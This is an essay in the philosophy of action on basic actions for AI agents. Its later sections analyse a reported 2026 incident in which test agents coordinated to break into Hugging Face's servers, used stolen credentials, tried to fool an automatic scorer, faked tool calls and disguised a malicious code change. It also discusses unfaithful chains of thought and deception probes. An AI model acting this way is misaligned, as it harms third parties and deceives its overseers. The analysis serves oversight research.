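The smallest candidate for a basic action is emitting a token. Everything else the agent does depends on its tokens, just as everything the man at the pump does depends on his muscles contracting. But he doesn't contract a particular muscle because he wants to, and he may not know that he has it. Similarly, a model may produce the name "Jackson" as the three tokens "Ja", "ck" and "son", and we have no reason to think it wants to produce "ck". Even if a user asks for the single word "yes", and this word happens to be one token,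 the agent wants to write the word rather than to emit a token. If the developers had divided text into smaller pieces, the agent would have carried out the same plan with two tokens.

The comparison with muscles isn't perfect. A model takes in each token before producing the next, whereas the man at the pump gets no such record of his contractions. His muscles are clearly part of him, while separate software picks the tokens from the model's probabilities. *Position* (2025) argues that we must at least be able to distinguish an agent from its environment. If the software belongs to the environment, the model only produces probabilities and never emits a token. If the software is part of the agent, picking a token is more like the firing of a nerve than like something the agent does.

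In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good results, a "primitive action" is one of the options that the designer's interface offers the agent at each step. In a video game such as CoinRun, these are simple controls for moving and jumping. When developers train a language model this way, they commonly treat each token as a primitive action. Davidson used the same term in a different sense. The designer fixes the list of primitive actions in advance, as Grosz and Kraus fix their basic-level actions, and doesn't need to ask what the agent wants or knows. Emitting a token can therefore be primitive without being basic in Goldman's sense. The list also stays the same when practice makes new actions basic for the agent.

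### Messages, tool calls and routines

*Language Agents* (Yao, 2024) describes agents that use a language model to reason about how to act, unlike earlier agents, which depended on extensive rules or learning. The text such an agent produces includes reasoning, messages to the user, and commands.

Writing a short message is a better candidate for a basic action than emitting a token. A chatbot that wants to tell someone that a shop has closed can write "It has closed" without first working out how to write it. Informing the person would be a further act, which the writing generates, although Frankish denies that chatbots inform anyone. Writing a longer message need not be basic, since an agent may write a report by making an outline and then filling in the sections. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that, in ordinary conversation, a language model has no strong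 distinction between acting and communicating. Tools introduce one, because the agent's commands have effects that don't depend on anyone reading them.

Wolfe, in *AI Agents from First Principles*, explains how a tool call works. The surrounding software reads the model's output and works out which tool it names and with what details. The software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model is processing, and the model continues from there. The same command in an essay about agents would delete nothing, as Pollack noticed about the delete command in her own paper. So writing the command counts as calling a tool only in the right setting, just as raising an arm counts as signalling only on the road. If we treat this as conventional generation, the act-tree for the deleted file looks like this:

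```
frees disk space
   |  causal
deletes the file
   |  causal
calls the delete tool
   |  conventional
writes the command
```

A driver who raises his arm at a corner has signalled even if nobody sees him, because the rules of the road make his gesture a signal. Suppose the agent writes a valid command, but the software that should run it has crashed. We could say that the agent called the tool without effect, since the command followed the rules for tool calls, or that it didn't call the tool at all, because nothing responded. On the second description, the lowest link in the act tree, from writing the command to calling the tool, is causal too.

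Whether the call itself is basic depends on how the agent makes it. Wolfe describes how developers can get a model to use tools either by training it on many examples or by explaining the tools in the prompt. An agent that has only the explanation must rely on knowing that it can call a tool by writing a command of a certain form, so writing the command is basic for it and calling the tool is not. After enough training on examples, an agent may no longer need this knowledge, just as Setiya's musician no longer needs to think about his fingers, and calling the tool would then be basic.

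We could look for this difference by changing the form of the commands and explaining the new form in the prompt. An agent that relies on the explanation should switch at once, but one with a practised habit might sometimes slip back into the old form. Amaya's work on human slips suggests looking for such mistakes. These slips would be only indirect evidence, because a trained agent might be able to make the call either way.

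If a series of acts can generate a larger one, a coding agent's routine is not basic in the way that tying a shoelace is for an adult. Suppose that whenever the agent changes a program, it runs the tests, saves the new version and sends a copy to the rest of the team, so regularly that it never writes out a plan. It still makes three separate calls, gets a result after each one, and can stop if a test fails. The question "Why?" also applies to each call, since the agent runs the tests to find out whether the new version is worth saving. No single call generates the routine, because each is only a stage of it, but the agent performs the routine by making all three.

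A developer could combine these three steps into a single tool. The agent would then make one call and might know nothing about the steps inside it. It could get a similar result by writing and running a script that carries out all three steps, though it would then presumably know what they were. People usually need practice before they can do more in one basic action, but an agent may be able to do so as soon as someone gives it a new tool.

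## Finding the description under which an AI agent acted

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators went through the text the agents produced as they worked, so we know a good deal about what the agents did, but it is harder to say under which descriptions they did it intentionally.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a target program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI had therefore told the agents to hack the target programs, but not Hugging Face. It meant them to work separately, without open internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one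 another messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR evaluates AI systems, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying some 1,300 transcripts. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness in their target could not lead to the flag. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flag without attacking the target. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would fail them if the record of their work showed they had got the flag the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got its flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this work did not improve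 the agents' scores.

### What one of the agents did

On Goldman's view, each of the 700 agents has its own act-tree. Here is a simplified one for a typical agent.

```
tries to get past a check that does not exist
   |
searches for information about the scorer
   |
reads private data                       exceeds the limits of its task
   |                                         |
   +-----------------------------------------+
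   |
breaks into Hugging Face's servers
   |
writes commands
```

The agent broke in by writing commands, often using a method that another agent had found. "Tricks the scorer" is not on the tree, because METR never saw the agents find a general way to trick it. We can say that the agent acted in order to trick the scorer, but not that it was tricking the scorer, as with the man at the pump and the Kingdom of Heaven.

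The agents broke into Hugging Face intentionally. METR quotes agents writing excitedly about each new kind of access, and describes how they divided the attack into separate jobs. This is evidence against the claim in Fortune (2026), published four weeks before METR's report, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". If that claim were true, the agents could reject Anscombe's question "Why?", as the man sawing Smith's plank could, because he didn't know it was Smith's.

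Fortune also quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is more plausible, because one agent noticed that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, although it went on using stolen credentials.

Many agents knew that they were exceeding the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. There is no sign that these agents exceeded the limits for its own sake, so exceeding them seems to have been a foreseen side effect. In this they resemble the hired man, who knows about the poison and goes on pumping. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

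The agents were trying to get past a check that, unknown to them, did not exist. Presumably, they also did not know that they were taking part in what OpenAI's technical report calls the first known unauthorised attack by an automated group of agents.

It is less clear whether the agents foresaw the trouble they would cause at Hugging Face, which had to shut them out of its systems. One agent considered keeping a method off the message board to avoid a "service patch". This suggests it expected someone to notice, but METR isn't sure the agent meant that.

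### The scorer or the answer keys

METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. To study their motives, its investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive each agent expressed.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
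| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also assigned each agent a primary motive. For about 60% of the agents, the motive was understanding or reaching the scorer, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or records of other attempts. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

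OpenAI describes the motive differently in its account of the incident, where it calls agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online "a primary driver". In both descriptions the agents' end is to pass the test without doing the task as OpenAI intended, but the means differ.

METR's description seems better for most of the agents, partly because OpenAI also reports that most of them already had the correct flag. An answer key that contained only the flag would have been useless to them. A record of someone successfully using the specified weakness would have been useful, but many agents were already confident that using it successfully was impossible. OpenAI's description fits some earlier episodes better. On 9 July, for example, an agent took over a program on another company's platform, hoping that an earlier run there had solved its task.

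The figures alone can't show which motive the agents acted on. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the main motives, and Davidson pointed out that someone with two reasons may act on only one of them. A single search could also serve both purposes, since a record of another attempt might contain a solution as well as clues about the scorer. METR's investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which might make the agents' motives look more innocent than they were. But this bias wouldn't obviously favour one kind of cheating over the other.

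It isn't certain that every agent was trying to pass its own test. Some agents risked failing, or ended their own runs early, to get information for the others. One reasoned that this sacrifice was rational because its own chances were perhaps already close to zero. OpenAI quotes another that noticed how far it had moved from its original task: "we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary". We might have to put helping the group at the top of such an agent's plan.

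*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, which three Google DeepMind researchers published in November 2025, warns that we may be unsure of a language model's goals as well as its beliefs. This was true at Hugging Face, where the investigators knew what task each agent had started with but couldn't tell from it what the agent wanted three days later.

### The reasons the agents wrote down

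METR's finding about motives depends on the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. This text is the nearest thing we have to an agent's answer to the question "Why?" The agents wrote it without being asked, while they were deciding what to do, so it isn't an excuse made up afterwards. But we still need to know whether the reasoning produced the action or merely accompanied it, like the respectable thought that the politician's friend in Anscombe's example has in mind while he hands over the money.

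The DeepMind researchers think that if a model clearly writes that it intends to deceive someone, we can generally conclude that it does. They also note that current models can do much less when they can't write out their reasoning. A model that carries out a long, complicated plan has therefore probably relied on what it wrote. The attack on Hugging Face lasted days and required agents to combine many discoveries, so their written reasoning probably influenced what they did.

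But the researchers also cite a 2025 finding by Arcuschin and colleagues that a model's chain of thought is not always faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what led to the output. A model can also leave its aims unstated, so we can't conclude that it is honest just because it writes nothing about deceiving anyone. The researchers expect this problem to grow, because future models may be able to do more without writing anything down, may write in a code, or may not reason in ordinary language at all.

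The reasoning is therefore better evidence for motives that appear in it than against motives that don't. METR can be fairly confident that the agents wanted to fool the scorer, since they wrote about it constantly. METR found that they only rarely wrote about deceiving people, but this is weaker evidence that they weren't trying to. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The DeepMind researchers say the most convincing evidence of an intention to deceive is an action that contradicts what someone has said. A chatbot only talks, but an agent also acts, so here we can compare the label with what the agent was doing.

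METR searched the transcripts for agents planning to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer, and found no evidence of it. At least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in falsifying the record of their *actions*, and about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, all of them apparently small tests. The agents would have had a motive to fake their reasoning too if they thought the scorer would read it, but they seem to have assumed that it wouldn't. METR doesn't know why.

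In these tests, we can learn more about what an agent did from its reasoning than from the record of its actions. In one case, the computer ran a different command from the harmless one the transcript appears to show. In its next piece of reasoning, the agent expressed excitement that the trick had worked.

Even sincere reasoning may not give a precise answer. METR says that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting to share. The DeepMind researchers give the example of someone who arrives at work without his keycard and says that he left it at home. There may be no answer to whether he believes he left it on the bed, in a cupboard or in his coat pocket. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether an agent wanted the scorer's source code in particular or anything that might be useful.

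### Changing the situation

We can also apply Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, on which an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the correct flag, so that outcome was guaranteed without anyone arranging it. In many cases they carried on with the attack for days afterwards, so by then they were not attacking Hugging Face to get the flag. According to METR, they continued because they believed that the flag wasn't enough.

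One of the main coordinators had the more ambitious hope that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents were supposed to attack. It assigned other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the break-in. This is what we would expect if the break-in was only a means. But the transcript ends soon afterwards, so perhaps the coordinator had run out of time.

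OpenAI's figures also suggest that the agents broke the rules because they were stuck. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. This 22% of the tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. If the agents had wanted to hack other companies for its own sake, we might expect agents with easier tasks to have joined in more often. However, an agent with an impossible task is also likely to work for longer, and OpenAI found that agents that did more reasoning were more likely to use the message board. Some may have joined only because they were still running when they came across it.

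In experiments after the incident, OpenAI deliberately changed the situation by giving models the software and standing instructions that it uses in its coding product, which encourage them to stay within bounds. In preliminary results, their tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of what it had been. This suggests that the models could respond to a limit when someone drew attention to it, but it doesn't show what the agents in July were after. If a man stops cutting through a garden when the owner puts up a sign, we learn that he wasn't determined to go that way no matter what, but not where he was going. OpenAI had also locked away the research model behind most of the attack, so these results may be better evidence about its other models.

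The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of this kind to establish whether an agent would have behaved even worse in other circumstances. That question was outside the scope of METR's own report, and it is different from the question of what the agents intended. The hired man might have been willing to do much worse than pump poisoned water, but this wouldn't show that he meant to poison anyone.

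Letting agents learn that the scorer checks only the flag would test METR's finding more directly. If METR is right, most of them should submit the flag and leave Hugging Face alone. METR had no access to the research model, so it couldn't try this.

Adding to the prompt might have other effects, as in Ward and colleagues' exchanges with GPT-4. When the DeepMind researchers told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, another developer's model, it kept to this so firmly that they think it really came to believe it. But when their prompts cast models in fictional roles, such as a secret agent guarding documents, many models dropped the role as soon as they were told to stop roleplaying. Similarly, if we told an agent that the scorer checks only the flag, it might take this as permission to submit a flag it hadn't earned. It would be better to let some agents find a copy of the scoring program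 with the extra check and others a copy without it, and to mention neither in their instructions.

Changing the situation can also help distinguish a plan from a habit. The DeepMind researchers describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is obviously sceptical, the whining is probably just a habit.

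The agents at Hugging Face kept changing their methods when something failed, so the attack was more than a trick of this kind. But their first step, searching their surroundings for a way round the problem, may have been closer to a habit. OpenAI found that such searching had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. If the search was a habit, the answer to "Why did they start looking there?" might give only a cause, as when we explain why the lights went out, and not a reason the agents had for looking.

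### Looking inside the model

If a model's words and actions leave its intention unclear, we might find it in the model's internal activity. Researchers can train a second program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in this activity, such as those that occur when the model is deceiving someone. METR worked from transcripts and messages, so it had no evidence of this kind about Hugging Face.

To train a probe, researchers need correctly labelled examples. A probe for deception needs clear cases of deception and of honesty, and the DeepMind researchers argue that we don't yet have the right ones. In some of the usual examples, the model may only be playing a part. If researchers instead label examples by what models write in their chains of thought, the probe may learn to recognise *writing about* deception and miss a model that deceives without writing about it. A probe for the agents'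 motives at Hugging Face would have the same problem, because we would already have to know which agents were after the scorer and which solutions, and we would probably have learned this from their written reasoning.

There may also be no single pattern to find. A chess program might often win by moving one piece out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent could learn to expect this, even though nothing inside the program represents that kind of move. The program searches through the possible moves each time and picks the best. A language model probably doesn't work quite this way, but the example shows that a system can behave as if it had a certain aim without containing anything identifiable as that aim.

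Suppose we found a pattern that occurs whenever an agent represents its action as outside the limits of its task. The pattern could show that an agent knew it was exceeding those limits even if it never wrote so, which would help us separate what it foresaw from what it didn't know. But it wouldn't show that the agent aimed to exceed them. The terror bomber and the strategic bomber both have the civilians' deaths in mind, though only the terror bomber aims at them.

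To find out what role the pattern plays, researchers would have to suppress it and see what the agent does. If an agent stops attacking Hugging Face when it no longer represents the scorer as checking its work, but keeps attacking when it no longer represents the attack as forbidden, it was probably attacking to get past the check. This would be good evidence only if suppressing the pattern left the rest of the agent's reasoning intact.
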